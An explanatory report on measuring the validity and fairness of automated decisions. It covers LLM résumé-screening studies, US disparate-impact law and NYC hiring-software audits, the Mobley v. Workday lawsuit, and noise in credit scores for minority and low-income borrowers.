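In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) started with résumés that met exactly the requirements in real job advertisements. They made weaker versions by removing one to three required qualifications and stronger versions by adding one to three preferred ones. A valid screener should choose the stronger candidate. It should also decline to choose between two equally qualified candidates whose résumés differ only in wording and in signs of race or gender.

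Most of the nine models chose the stronger candidate more than 95% of the time when the candidates differed by three qualifications. When they differed by only one, the best model, Claude Sonnet 4, was right in 87% to 93% of cases, depending on which AI had written the résumés. Llama 3.3 70B was right in 44% to 50%, mostly because it declined to choose. On real résumés from a Reddit forum, the models' average success rate fell by a further 9 percentage points. When software engineers were equally qualified, GPT-5 correctly declined to choose 98% of the time, while the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B did so only 18% of the time. Some models justified a choice by citing "better formatting" when the formatting was similar.

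Chen and Xiao (2026) ran a close equivalent of the file-format test in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*. They wrote résumés for 102 invented candidates and changed only the presentation, for example by turning bullet points into paragraphs or imitating the errors that occur when software extracts text from a file. The most accurate model gave the stronger candidate the higher score in 78% of pairs, but changing the presentation altered its verdict in 30% of comparisons. The other models' verdicts changed in 29% to 46% of comparisons.

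These figures probably overstate the harm. About a fifth of the pairs were equally qualified candidates, for whom a tiny change in score can reverse the order, and a verdict also counted as altered if a tie became a preference. All the models were small and fairly old. The study also included two simple keyword-matching programs, which were reliable, changing their verdicts only 4% to 5% of the time, but not valid, because they scored the stronger candidate higher in fewer than half of the pairs.

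Newer models have similar problems. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested four of them on 210 résumés for 14 jobs in India. When comparing two résumés, all four models chose the stronger one significantly more often if it came second. Two, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Nemotron-3-Ultra, chose it less than half the time if it came first.

Results also depended on whether a model was asked for a score or a decision. When Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications from a candidate for a software engineering job, MiniMax-M3 lowered the candidate's average score from 72 to 59.5 out of 100. But when asked for a yes-or-no decision, it shortlisted both versions every time. Scores also weren't comparable across models. The cutoff that best matched each model's own shortlisting decisions ranged from 53 to 73, so a candidate with a score of 60 would pass with two of the models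 and fail with the other two.

An applicant's name should not affect the result either. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models on pairs of profiles that differed only in whether the name was typical of Black or white Americans. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, advanced candidates with white-sounding names 2.1 percentage points more often. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white-sounding names, and nine favoured Black-sounding ones, by up to 3.0 points. Most of the later models also favoured women. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no clear gap by race or gender. The apparent reversal after 2023 is less certain than the results for each model, because only one older model was tested.

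Names can affect many decisions even when the gap between groups is small. Llama-3.1-8B had a gap of 3.0 points, but it made different decisions about the two candidates in 15% of the pairs. It favoured the Black-sounding name in about 9% and the white-sounding name in about 6%, so most of the differences cancelled out. An audit that looked only at the group gap would miss most of these arbitrary decisions.

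Roy and colleagues found something similar with Indian surnames. Surnames associated with disadvantaged castes and tribes made no significant difference overall, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored one version of a surgeon's résumé 30 under the name Rahul Damor and 70 under Rahul Tiwari. The researchers chose such examples after seeing the results, and some favored the disadvantaged surname, so the examples are better evidence of instability than of caste bias.

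A model can also be valid and still treat groups unequally. When Castleman and colleagues made the models choose between equally qualified candidates, several that were good at recognising stronger candidates still selected white men least often. GPT-5 showed almost no difference between groups. An employer therefore has to test for both validity and equal treatment.

### Should personality count?

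The faults described so far are measurement failures. An employer that wants outgoing staff and an applicant who objects to personality tests have the same reason to reject a score that depends on the file format.

A perfect test of conscientiousness would predict performance somewhat better than the tests behind the 2022 estimate, but probably not by much. An employer that hires thousands of people might still value the small advantage. A rejected applicant might object that people can study for a job knowledge test but cannot easily change their personality, and that it is unfair to turn someone away for a trait when many people with that trait would do the job well. The employer and the applicant could disagree about this even if they accepted all the same figures.

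Better measurement can nevertheless make a value disagreement less important. On cognitive tests, the average scores of Black and white Americans differ by 0.79 standard deviations, compared with 0.23 for structured interviews. Employers who wanted both high performance and a diverse workforce therefore seemed to face a hard choice. Under older estimates, dropping the cognitive test from a combination of six methods reduced validity from 0.66 to 0.46. Under the revised estimates, validity falls only from 0.61 to 0.56. Sackett and colleagues say that some organisations might now make the value judgement that the test's contribution to prediction does not justify the loss of diversity. The revision greatly reduced how much validity an employer would have to give up for diversity, though it did not show how much diversity is worth.

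People can also disagree about what good performance is. Sackett and colleagues note that "performance" may cover completing tasks, helping colleagues and avoiding misconduct, and that studies often do not report which of these the supervisors rated. It can also mean the best that someone can do under observation or what they usually do over several months. Two managers who agree to hire "the best performers" may therefore mean different things, and valid tests of those things could rank the same applicants differently.

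The résumé studies avoid this problem because the stronger candidate has every relevant qualification the weaker one has, plus at least one more. Real pairs of applicants are seldom like this. If one has five more years of experience and the other has a relevant degree, the employer may be able to learn from performance data which background usually leads to better work, but only after deciding what counts as better.

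## Hiring audits and the dispute over what counts as fair

A hiring tool that correctly identifies the best applicants may still select far more people from one group than from another. American discrimination law and New York City's rules for hiring software both start from this gap, but its size does not show whether the tool misjudged one group or judged everyone correctly by a standard that some people reject.

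### Disparate impact in three steps

Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a neutral practice can be unlawful because of its unequal effects. The doctrine goes back to the US Supreme Court's decision in Griggs v. Duke Power Co. (1971), a case about a company that required a high-school diploma and certain test scores for its better jobs. Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers employment, in 1991. JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026) gives a short history.

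Knappenberger (2026), in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, describes the three steps of a disparate impact case. First, the applicants show that a particular practice causes a significant gap between groups. The employer can then answer that the practice serves a legitimate business purpose. If the employer succeeds, the applicants can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative, which is another practice that would serve the same purpose with a smaller gap.

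Parsons Behle & Latimer's *DOJ Issues Opinion Stating EEOC Disparate Impact Guidelines Are Unconstitutional* (2026) gives the example of a rule that employees must be able to lift 100 pounds. More women than men would fail, so the employer has to show that the business needs the rule. Even if a warehouse showed that, women could still win by showing that a test using the warehouse's own lifting equipment would identify capable workers just as well.

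The second and third steps can help find the cause of a gap. The second tests whether a requirement is related to the job, which is close to testing whether it is valid. The third resembles the label-swap test in the hospital case, because it keeps the employer's goal fixed and tests whether a less harmful practice could serve it. But the doctrine also settles a question of values in the employer's favour. If a practice serves the business and nobody can find an equally good alternative, the employer may keep it, however large the gap.

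Regulators often measure the gap between groups with the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If an employer selects 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.20 / 0.30, or about 0.67. Under the "four-fifths rule" in the federal *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of disparate impact.

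The rule is a rough guide. An employer that selects 3 of 10 men and 2 of 10 women also has a ratio of 0.67, but hiring one more woman would close the gap. With 10,000 applicants in each group, selection rates of 50% and 47% give a ratio of 0.94, which passes, even though a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 times. Courts therefore also look at statistical significance.

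### A perfect tool with an impact ratio of 0.5

Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply to a large employer, and 50 people in group A and 25 in group B would do the job well. A tool that makes no errors selects exactly those 75 people, yet its impact ratio is 0.25 / 0.50 = 0.5, far below the four-fifths threshold.

Everyone can accept these figures and still disagree about whether the result is fair. The employer may say it hired every suitable applicant and nobody else. A critic may reply that people in group B went to worse schools, and that employers should help make up for this. To reach a ratio of 0.8 without turning away any suitable applicant, the employer would have to hire 15 people from group B who would not do the job well. To reach it without hiring anyone unsuitable, it would have to reject 19 people from group A who would do the job well. Better measurement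 cannot establish whether the higher ratio justifies either choice, so this is a value disagreement.

Now suppose that nobody observed who would do the job well. The figure of 25 came from a model trained on supervisors' ratings of past employees, and the supervisors underrated people from group B. In fact, 50 applicants in each group would do the job well. The tool still predicts the ratings perfectly and still has an impact ratio of 0.5, but it has rejected 25 people the employer would have wanted. The employer and the critic now have the same reason to object. This is a measurement failure because the ratings were a bad proxy for performance, just as spending was a bad proxy for illness.

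Biased ratings may explain only part of the gap. If 40 people in group B would do the job well, biased ratings account for 15 of the 25 missing selections. Correcting the ratings would raise the ratio to 0.8, and any remaining complaint would be about values.

The impact ratio is 0.5 in all three versions, so investigators need other evidence to tell them apart. They could compare supervisors' ratings of employees from the two groups whose work is equally good by a measure that does not depend on a supervisor's opinion, such as the number of insurance claims processed correctly. If group B's ratings are lower, the ratings are probably biased. This check requires such a measure, and it can miss bias if supervisors also give one group the harder claims.

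### True and observed qualities

People often argue about a hiring gap without any of this evidence, and they fill in the missing facts differently. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2021), in *The (Im)possibility of Fairness*, explain this by separating people's true qualities, such as an applicant's ability, from observed ones, such as test scores, school grades and past ratings. A tool can use only the observed qualities to decide, and these may distort the true ones more for some groups than for others.

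Friedler and colleagues describe two assumptions people make about how observed qualities relate to true ones. The first, "what you see is what you get", is that observed qualities reliably reflect true ones. Someone who assumes this will conclude from the ratings that the base rate, the share of a group who would do the job well, is 50% in group A and 25% in group B. The second, "we're all equal", is that the groups do not differ in the true quality, so any difference in the ratings must come from distorted measurement. Someone who assumes this will put both base rates at 50%.

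Which tool looks fair depends on whether one assumes the ratings are accurate. Forcing equal selection rates treats equally able applicants differently if the ratings are accurate, and following the ratings does so if they are distorted. Nobody observes true ability directly, so the tool's data cannot show which assumption is right.

If "we're all equal" is a claim about who could do the job today, perfect measurement would settle whether it is true. But some people mean that the groups would have been equal with the same opportunities, and that employers should treat them as equal now. Someone who holds this view could accept the figure of 25 and still reject the result. Two people who both say that the groups are "equally able" may therefore mean different things.

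Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025), in *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI*, offer a way to bring such differences into the open. They adapt a principle from political philosophy that divides people's characteristics into "morally decisive" ones, which can justify different treatment, and "morally arbitrary" ones, which cannot. A system is fair if

F(b | s, d) = F(b | s′, d)

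for every level d of the decisive characteristics and any two groups s and s′. Here b is the benefit or harm that a person receives and F is its distribution. In other words, people who are alike in the ways that matter should have the same prospects, whichever group they belong to.

The perfect tool passes this test if d means "would do the job well today", because it selects everyone in both groups who would and no one who wouldn't. Suppose that 25 more people in group B would have done the job well if they had gone to the same schools as group A. If d means "would do the job well after equal schooling", there are 50 such people in each group, and the tool fails because it selects all of them in group A but only half in group B.

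Truong and colleagues wrote their framework for systems that generate text and images, and they acknowledge that it does not settle which characteristics should be decisive. But it does require people to define "equally qualified" before anyone calculates a ratio.

### When definitions of fairness conflict

Even people who agree on the base rates may judge an imperfect tool by different standards. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2017) considers three reasonable ones. The first is calibration, which requires, for example, that 70% of the people in each group who score 0.7 would do the job well. The second requires that suitable applicants have the same average score in both groups, and the third requires the same for unsuitable applicants. The paper proves that a score can meet all three only if the groups have equal base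 rates or the score predicts perfectly.

The proof is short. Let p be a group's base rate, y the average score of its suitable applicants and x the average score of its unsuitable ones. If the score is calibrated, the group's overall average must equal its base rate:

py + (1 − p)x = p

Unless y is 1, this rearranges to

x / (1 − y) = p / (1 − p)

If x and y are the same in both groups, the left side is too, so the right side must also be the same. But the right side is 1 when p is 50% and 1/3 when p is 25%. The only exception is a perfect score, with y = 1 and x = 0, which satisfies the first equation for any base rate.

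In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) gave a similar result for tools that make a yes-or-no decision:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of unsuitable applicants whom the tool selects. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of suitable applicants whom it rejects. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of selected applicants who are suitable. If PPV and FNR are the same in both groups but p differs, FPR must also differ unless the tool selects no unsuitable applicants. The invented COMPAS example earlier in this report follows the same formula.

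In the hiring example, suppose an imperfect tool misses 20% of the suitable applicants in each group, and 80% of the people it selects from each group are suitable. It selects 40 suitable and 10 unsuitable people from group A, and 20 suitable and 5 unsuitable people from group B. The tool therefore selects 20% of the unsuitable applicants in group A (10 of 50) but only about 7% in group B (5 of 75).

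The table compares this tool with the perfect one and with an employer that hires every suitable applicant and then adds people from group B until the selection rates are equal.

| | Perfect tool | Imperfect tool | Equal selection rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| People selected from A and B | 50 and 25 | 50 and 25 | 50 and 50 |
| Share of those selected who are suitable, A and B | 100% and 100% | 80% and 80% | 100% and 50% |
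| Suitable applicants rejected, A and B | 0% and 0% | 20% and 20% | 0% and 0% |
| Unsuitable applicants selected, A and B | 0% and 0% | 20% and 7% | 0% and 33% |
| Impact ratio | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Perfect prediction removes the conflict between calibration and equal error rates. When PPV is 1, the middle term of Chouldechova's formula is zero, so the false positive rate is zero in each group, whatever the base rates are. The conflict with equal selection rates remains, because a tool's selection rate is p(1 − FNR) / PPV, which equals p when the tool makes no errors. A perfect tool therefore selects the two groups at equal rates only if their base rates are equal.

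Better technology affects the two disputes differently. People who disagree about whether a tool should be calibrated or have equal error rates are arguing about who should bear its mistakes. A more accurate tool gives them less to argue about, even if their values do not change. But no hiring tool comes close to perfect prediction, so for now employers cannot avoid this choice. Greater accuracy does not help people who want equal selection rates unless it also reveals that the base rates are closer than the old data suggested.

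### What New York City's audits measure

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, was the first law to require bias audits of hiring software. An employer may not use an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates in advance that it uses the tool.

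The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of these, such as Hispanic women. If the tool makes a yes-or-no decision, the ratios compare selection rates. If it gives a score, they compare the share of each group that scores above the overall median. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 has complied and may keep using the tool.

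The law does not require auditors to check whether the tool predicts job performance. The perfect and imperfect tools in the table would receive identical audits, although the imperfect one turned away 15 suitable people and selected 15 unsuitable ones. The audits also leave out age and disability.

Using the median can hide a large gap. Suppose scores in two equally large groups follow bell curves of the same width, but the average in group B is a quarter of a standard deviation lower. About 55% of group A and 45% of group B score above the median, a ratio of 0.82, which passes the four-fifths rule. But if the employer interviews only the top 5% of applicants, it will choose about 6.3% of group A and 3.7% of group B, a ratio of 0.60.

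Pooling data can also hide disparities. The city's rules often let an employer rely on an audit that combines data from several employers using the same tool. Suppose one employer selects 50% of group A and 25% of group B, while another does the reverse. If each group has as many applicants at one employer as at the other, the pooled selection rates are equal and their ratio is 1. The audit would not show applicants the gap at either company.

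Published ratios are also a poor way to rank employers. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* uses the example of self-driving cars to argue that counts gathered for a regulator cannot support comparisons unless someone has defined the population they are drawn from. A company whose cars drive more miles has more opportunities for crashes. For hiring, the relevant population is the people who apply. Suppose the employer with the perfect tool stops advertising in places where it attracts many unsuitable applicants from group B, and so receives 50 applications from the group instead of 100. Its impact ratio rises from 0.5 to 1, even though it still hires the same 25 people from the group.

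Few employers have published audits. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. But the law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. A missing audit may mean that the employer broke the law, that it uses no such tool, or that it thinks recruiters make the real decisions. Employers with bad results have the strongest reason to conclude that the law does not apply to them, so the published ratios probably look better than a full set would.

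Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that the city can impose penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day. However, the New York State Comptroller found in *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025) that the city had done little to look for violations. The city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years, which is unsurprising because applicants seldom know what software an employer uses.

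An audit could better identify the cause by repeating the test from the hospital case, which checks whether people with the same score go on to perform equally well in each group. If people from group B consistently do better than their scores predict, the tool underrates them. But employers have performance records only for the people they hired, and bias in those records could hide the problem.

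### The federal retreat from disparate impact

Federal enforcement used to put some pressure on employers to produce such evidence. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to end disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026). The order told federal agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, to give disparate-impact cases low priority. The government has since restricted the doctrine in health care and lending too.

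In February 2026 the head of the EEOC asked the Justice Department whether the commission's reading of Title VII was constitutional. The department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) answered in June that it was not. The office argued that the *Uniform Guidelines*, the source of the four-fifths rule, create liability for unequal effects alone and so push employers to make decisions based on race. It reads the law as forbidding only practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination.

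Knappenberger reports that the opinion would change each step of a case. Applicants would need stronger proof that the practice itself caused the gap. Employers would only have to show that the practice was rational, convenient or helpful for a valid purpose. Selection methods such as aptitude tests would count as job-related unless someone showed otherwise. Any alternative would have to serve the employer's purpose equally well.

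Law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson dispute this in an essay whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026). They argue that Title VII does not require hiring in proportion to race and that the opinion offers no evidence that the doctrine forces employers to discriminate. The example of the perfect tool supports their first point, since an employer could lawfully keep it despite a ratio of 0.5. Evidence could narrow the factual dispute over whether employers quietly adjust their hiring to avoid lawsuits, but how much unintended inequality the law should tolerate is a question of values.

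The proposed standard would make measurement failures harder to find. In the version of the example with biased ratings, the employer's reason for using its tool is plausible because past ratings sound relevant to future performance. If a plausible reason is enough to defend the tool, the employer never has to check the ratings, and nobody learns that 50 people in group B were suitable instead of 25.

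The opinion does not bind the courts. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that the opinion leaves Title VII unchanged and does not end private lawsuits or claims under state law. Some states have moved in the opposite direction. Mills reports that since October 2026 Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

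### Mobley v. Workday

The most prominent private case concerns Workday, a human resources software company that says more than 11,500 organisations use its products. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through its software and received only rejections, some within hours. Judge Rita Lin rejected his claim that Workday meant to discriminate but let the disparate-impact claim proceed, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). No court has yet decided whether the tools discriminate.

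The applicants allege that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing workforces. If so, the tools may use resemblance to current staff as a proxy for suitability, and any bias in past hiring would become a measurement failure. Workday denies the allegation and says its technology assesses only qualifications. If Workday is right and those qualifications predict performance equally well for every group, the case is closer to that of the perfect tool, and any remaining gap raises a question of values.

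In June 2026 Lin also let a claim proceed that the software can screen people out through "proxy indicators" of disability or illness, such as gaps in their employment history (Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026)). An employer might take a gap as a sign of unreliability when the applicant was recovering from surgery. If such gaps don't predict later performance, rejecting people for them is a measurement failure. If they predict slightly worse performance on average, people may still disagree about whether an employer should penalize someone for an illness.

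The court has also had to separate Workday's part in a rejection from the employer's. According to Strydom (2026), in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer’s Own Settings*, the court reasoned in July 2024 that a spreadsheet's maker is not responsible if an employer uses it to remove everyone over 40, but that Workday might be responsible because its tools allegedly reject some candidates and recommend others, which is normally a recruiter's job. In May 2025 the court let people aged 40 and over join a nationwide age discrimination claim, but only if Workday's AI had processed their applications. It postponed deciding whether the employers' preferences or Workday's algorithms caused any disparate impact.

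Whether a hiring bias comes from the employer's criteria or from the algorithm partly matches the distinction between value disagreement and measurement failure. An employer that deliberately asks for recent graduates has chosen a goal, and older applicants may object to the goal itself. An algorithm that ranks older applicants lower when the employer asked only for certain skills has probably measured those skills badly. But an employer's criterion can also be a poor proxy, for example if the employer asks for recent graduates only because it wants people who know current software.

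Very little evidence is available to settle the matter. Strydom reports that Workday's bias tests of Candidate Skills Match, a tool that compares an applicant's skills with a job posting, are legally privileged because Workday's lawyers used them to give advice. The court also refused to make Workday hand over its customers' data on applicants. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday says the data the applicants did obtain contain no ages and that their expert therefore did not analyse age. If Workday is right, the applicants cannot use those data to calculate even the impact ratio for the age claim.

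On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to refuse the applicants' request for a class action and to break up the group bringing age claims, which more than 15,000 people have joined. It argued that for most of them there is no evidence that its AI ever scored their applications. It also said that applicants, in their sworn statements, described the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not.

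Comparing employers with and without the AI is a sensible way to look for its effect, but this version is weak. The applicants, citing a Workday witness, say people submitted more than 356 million applications through the software in 2024 and employers made about 27 million offers, so roughly 92% of applications ended without one. Most people would report rejection or silence from both sets of employers even if the AI had considerably lowered their chances. The statements also come from people who joined the lawsuit because they had not been hired.

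Mobley's own run of more than 100 rejections also does not show what caused them, because the chance of success varies greatly between applicants and jobs. If every application had the average chance, fewer than one person in 2,000 would fail that many times in a row. Comparing each group's selection rates at the same employers before and after they switched on the AI would be more informative, but it would require customer data that the court declined to order Workday to produce. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

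## Credit scores that are less accurate for some borrowers

The people suing Workday cannot get the data needed to test its software. Researchers who study American credit scores have had better access, because credit bureaus hold files on nearly every adult and sometimes share them with the names removed. These files show that a score can harm a group, even if it is not too low for the group on average, when it predicts less accurately which members of that group will repay.

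### What a credit score predicts

Lenders want to know an applicant's creditworthiness, or how likely the person is to repay. They cannot observe this in advance, so they rely on credit scores, which specialist companies calculate from a person's credit file. The file lists loans, balances and missed payments. Standard scores predict whether the person will fall at least 90 days behind on a debt within about two years.

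A sparse file makes the prediction noisier, so the score is more often far too high or far too low. Suppose one borrower misses 1 payment in 50 at random and another misses 1 in 20. After a year of monthly payments, the first has a 78% chance of having missed none and the second has a 54% chance, so a year without missed payments is weak evidence of which kind of borrower someone is. After ten years the chances are 9% and 0.2%, which makes the first borrower about 42 times as likely to have a clean record. A score based on a short file is still reliable in the sense used earlier, because recalculating it from the same file gives the same number, but its validity is low.

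*Advancing the Credit Ecosystem* (Zhao and Cochran, 2025) cites government estimates that about 32 million American adults had no credit score in 2020. By a broader count, about 69 million had either no credit file or a "thin" one with at most two accounts.

### The gap in accuracy

Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, linked the credit files of 50 million Americans with marketing and property records. They took income estimates from the credit bureau and used names and addresses to infer who belonged to a racial or ethnic minority. They then tested how well VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, predicted which mortgage applicants would default.

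The main measure was the ROC AUC, which shows how well the score ranked applicants who kept up with payments above those who defaulted. It was 0.805 for minority applicants, 7% lower than the 0.863 for non-minority applicants. It was 0.787 for the quarter of applicants with the lowest incomes, 9% lower than the 0.868 for everyone else.

Minority applicants may also have lower scores, which is a separate issue from how accurate those scores are. *The Determinants of Credit Access in the United States* reports a median score of 743 for white people and 604 for Black people, with the gap appearing before age 30. This gap could exist even if every score were correct. The ROC AUC measures only whether a score ranks people within a group in the right order, so a low group average does not reduce it.

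### Applicants who never got the loan

Lenders, like employers, see outcomes only for the people they accept. Blattner and Nelson counted 27.4 million rejections and 20.3 million approvals, so this selective labels problem was large. Testing the score only on approved applicants could be misleading, because a bank that lends to someone with a low score often has another reason for confidence, such as a large deposit. Approved applicants with low scores therefore probably repay more often than the rejected ones would have.

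Blattner and Nelson estimated the risk of rejected applicants in two ways. The simpler way was to check whether the applicants fell at least 90 days behind on other debts, such as credit cards and car loans, in the two years after applying. About nine in ten of the rejected applicants had some other form of credit.

Default on other debts is a useful but rough proxy for mortgage default. Among approved applicants, 42% of those who fell seriously behind on other debts also fell behind on their mortgage, compared with 4% of the rest. But about two-thirds of the people who fell behind on their mortgage had no serious trouble with other debts. The link is therefore weaker than Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, suggests when it describes car loans and similar debts as correlating "very closely" with mortgage default. The proxy would distort the comparison if it were less accurate for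 one group.

The second method relied on the Community Reinvestment Act, a 1977 law that encourages banks to lend in poorer areas. Regulators examine banks at fixed intervals, and banks approve more loans in these areas shortly before an examination. The extra borrowers are people the bank would otherwise have narrowly rejected. If a bank makes 10 extra loans and has 3 extra defaults, their default rate is 30%. If the bank knew nothing about its applicants, this rate would equal the average for all borrowers, so the further it is above the average, the better the bank must be at telling applicants apart.

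Blattner and Nelson combined these default rates with approval rates and credit scores in a statistical model, and estimated that the noise in the scores had a standard deviation 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for others. The model implied an AUC gap of 5% for minority applicants and 10% for low-income ones, close to the 7% and 9% from the first method. The two methods have different weaknesses, so their agreement makes the result more convincing. The low-income estimate is less certain because examinations had a weaker effect on lending to that group.

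The extra borrowers can also be used to test for prejudice. If banks held minority applicants to a stricter standard, those who only just got a loan should default less often than non-minority borrowers in the same position. The default rates were similar, at 6.9% and 6.3%, although the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate difference.

### How noise affects good applicants

An invented example shows how noise alone can cost someone a loan. Suppose that applicants' true quality as borrowers follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that each person's score is their true quality plus noise. The noise has a standard deviation, σ, of 1 for people with thick files and 2.2 for people with thin ones. A high score may come from high quality or from lucky noise, so the lender should discount it:

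expected quality = score × 1 / (1 + σ²)

Two applicants each have a score of +2. Expected quality is 2 × 1/2 = 1.0 for the applicant with the thick file and 2 × 1/5.84, or about 0.34, for the one with the thin file. If the lender approves anyone whose expected quality is at least 0.5, it accepts the first and refuses the second. This can happen even if the lender knows nothing about their race and the two are equally good borrowers.

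Under this rule, an applicant with a thick file needs a score of 1.0 and one with a thin file needs 2.92. The lender approves 24% of the first group and 11% of the second, although the two groups are equally creditworthy. Among people whose true quality is above 0.5, it approves 54% of those with thick files and 22% of those with thin ones.

Noise can also help people. A score of −2 implies an expected quality of −1.0 for the applicant with the thick file and −0.34 for the one with the thin file, so a lender that requires an expected quality of at least −0.5 would approve only the second. Uncertainty hurts a group when lenders are selective, as they were with minority mortgage applicants, approving about 37% of them.

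The example exaggerates the amount of noise. Blattner and Nelson estimate that true risk varied far more than the noise did. By their figures, a lender relying on the score alone should discount a minority applicant's distance from the group average by about 13%, and a non-minority applicant's by about 2%. In the example, the discounts are 83% and 50%.

Blattner and Nelson simulated a mortgage market in which credit scores were as precise for minority applicants as for others. The approval rate for minority applicants rose from 37.4% to 45.4%, while the rate for others stayed at 54.5%, so the gap fell by nearly half, from 17.1 to 9.1 percentage points. The paper's abstract gives a reduction of about half for disadvantaged groups in general, but the gap for low-income applicants fell only from 17.8 to 17.0 points. More precise scores helped lenders find good low-income borrowers, but also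 helped them identify others they had been approving by mistake. The simulation left out interest rates and kept each group's true default risk unchanged, so it shows only the effect of noise in the scores.

### The refit test

The noise could come from the scoring model or the data. American law forbids lenders from using race in a score, so they must apply one formula to everyone. That formula may fit the majority best because most of the training data come from them. If so, a better model would solve the problem.

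To find out, Blattner and Nelson built their own models from the credit files of 364,979 mortgage applicants. They used logistic regression, the traditional method, and newer machine-learning methods such as XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. They also fitted a separate model to each group, and a single model that gave both groups equal weight. The table shows the ROC AUC for some of these models on applicants left out of the training data.

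| Model | Non-minority | Minority | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| VantageScore | 0.829 | 0.774 | 0.055 |
| Logistic regression | 0.835 | 0.786 | 0.049 |
| XGBoost, one model for everyone | 0.887 | 0.840 | 0.047 |
| XGBoost, separate models | 0.887 | 0.839 | 0.048 |
| XGBoost, groups weighted equally | 0.886 | 0.840 | 0.046 |

None of the changes narrowed the gap much, so the data probably caused most of it. Better methods were still worthwhile, because XGBoost ranked minority applicants more accurately than VantageScore ranked non-minority applicants.

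This refit test can help diagnose other systems. Investigators keep the data and the prediction target fixed, change only the model, and check whether the accuracy gap closes. If it does, the model caused the gap. If the gap stays about the same, they should examine the data next.

Blattner and Nelson found that minority and low-income applicants more often had credit files that are hard to score. VantageScore's AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for those with 10 to 14. It was also lower for people who had defaulted before. Differences in the length, variety and default history of files accounted for 46% of the accuracy gap for minority applicants and 53% for low-income applicants.

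The rest of the gap was mostly among people who had never defaulted. Adding records of payday loans did not narrow it, which counts against one possible explanation, that these people had borrowed from lenders that do not report to the main bureaus. Their incomes may also have been less stable, which would make a first default harder to predict. In that case, part of the gap is ordinary prediction error that a fuller credit file would not remove.

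Zhao and Cochran's newer study does not contradict the refit test, although the AUC gap between white borrowers and Black or Hispanic borrowers was smaller with machine learning (0.014) than with logistic regression (0.025). The study's logistic regression had an unusually large gap. The commercial credit score that lenders already use had a gap of about 0.014 in the same study, so machine learning did not narrow the gap compared with that score.

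### Adding bank records and bills

If thin files cause much of the noise, lenders could look for information elsewhere. Zhao and Cochran tested cash-flow data from bank accounts, which show income, balances and spending, including rent. Their employer, the non-profit research group FinRegLab, published the study with support from JPMorgan Chase and Capital One. The study covered 424,546 people who opened a credit account in 2018 or 2019.

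The bank data raised the machine-learning model's AUC only slightly, from 0.883 to 0.885. Switching from logistic regression to machine learning had raised AUC more, from 0.865 to 0.883. With the bank data, the gap between white borrowers and Black or Hispanic borrowers narrowed from 0.014 to 0.012.

Better predictions led to fewer loans for people with lower incomes in a simulation by Zhao and Cochran. They modeled a cautious lender that accepts applicants with a predicted default risk of up to 3%. When they added bank data to a traditional credit score using logistic regression, the approval rate fell from 41.4% to 38.2% for people with incomes of $51,000 or less, and rose from 69.7% to 71.5% for everyone else. The lender also approved fewer of the low-income borrowers who later defaulted, so at least some of the people it now refused were better off without the loan.

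These results leave out most of the people whom the new data might help. Everyone in the study had already obtained credit, and only about 2,000 had no score under the most widely used models, while about 3,000 had a score but no more than two accounts. A machine-learning model that used bank data alone had an AUC of 0.80, which is worse than a credit score but could be valuable for someone who has no score. A study of more than 38,000 business loans also suggests that bank data help most when there is little history, because it found the data particularly useful for judging young firms (FinRegLab, 2025).

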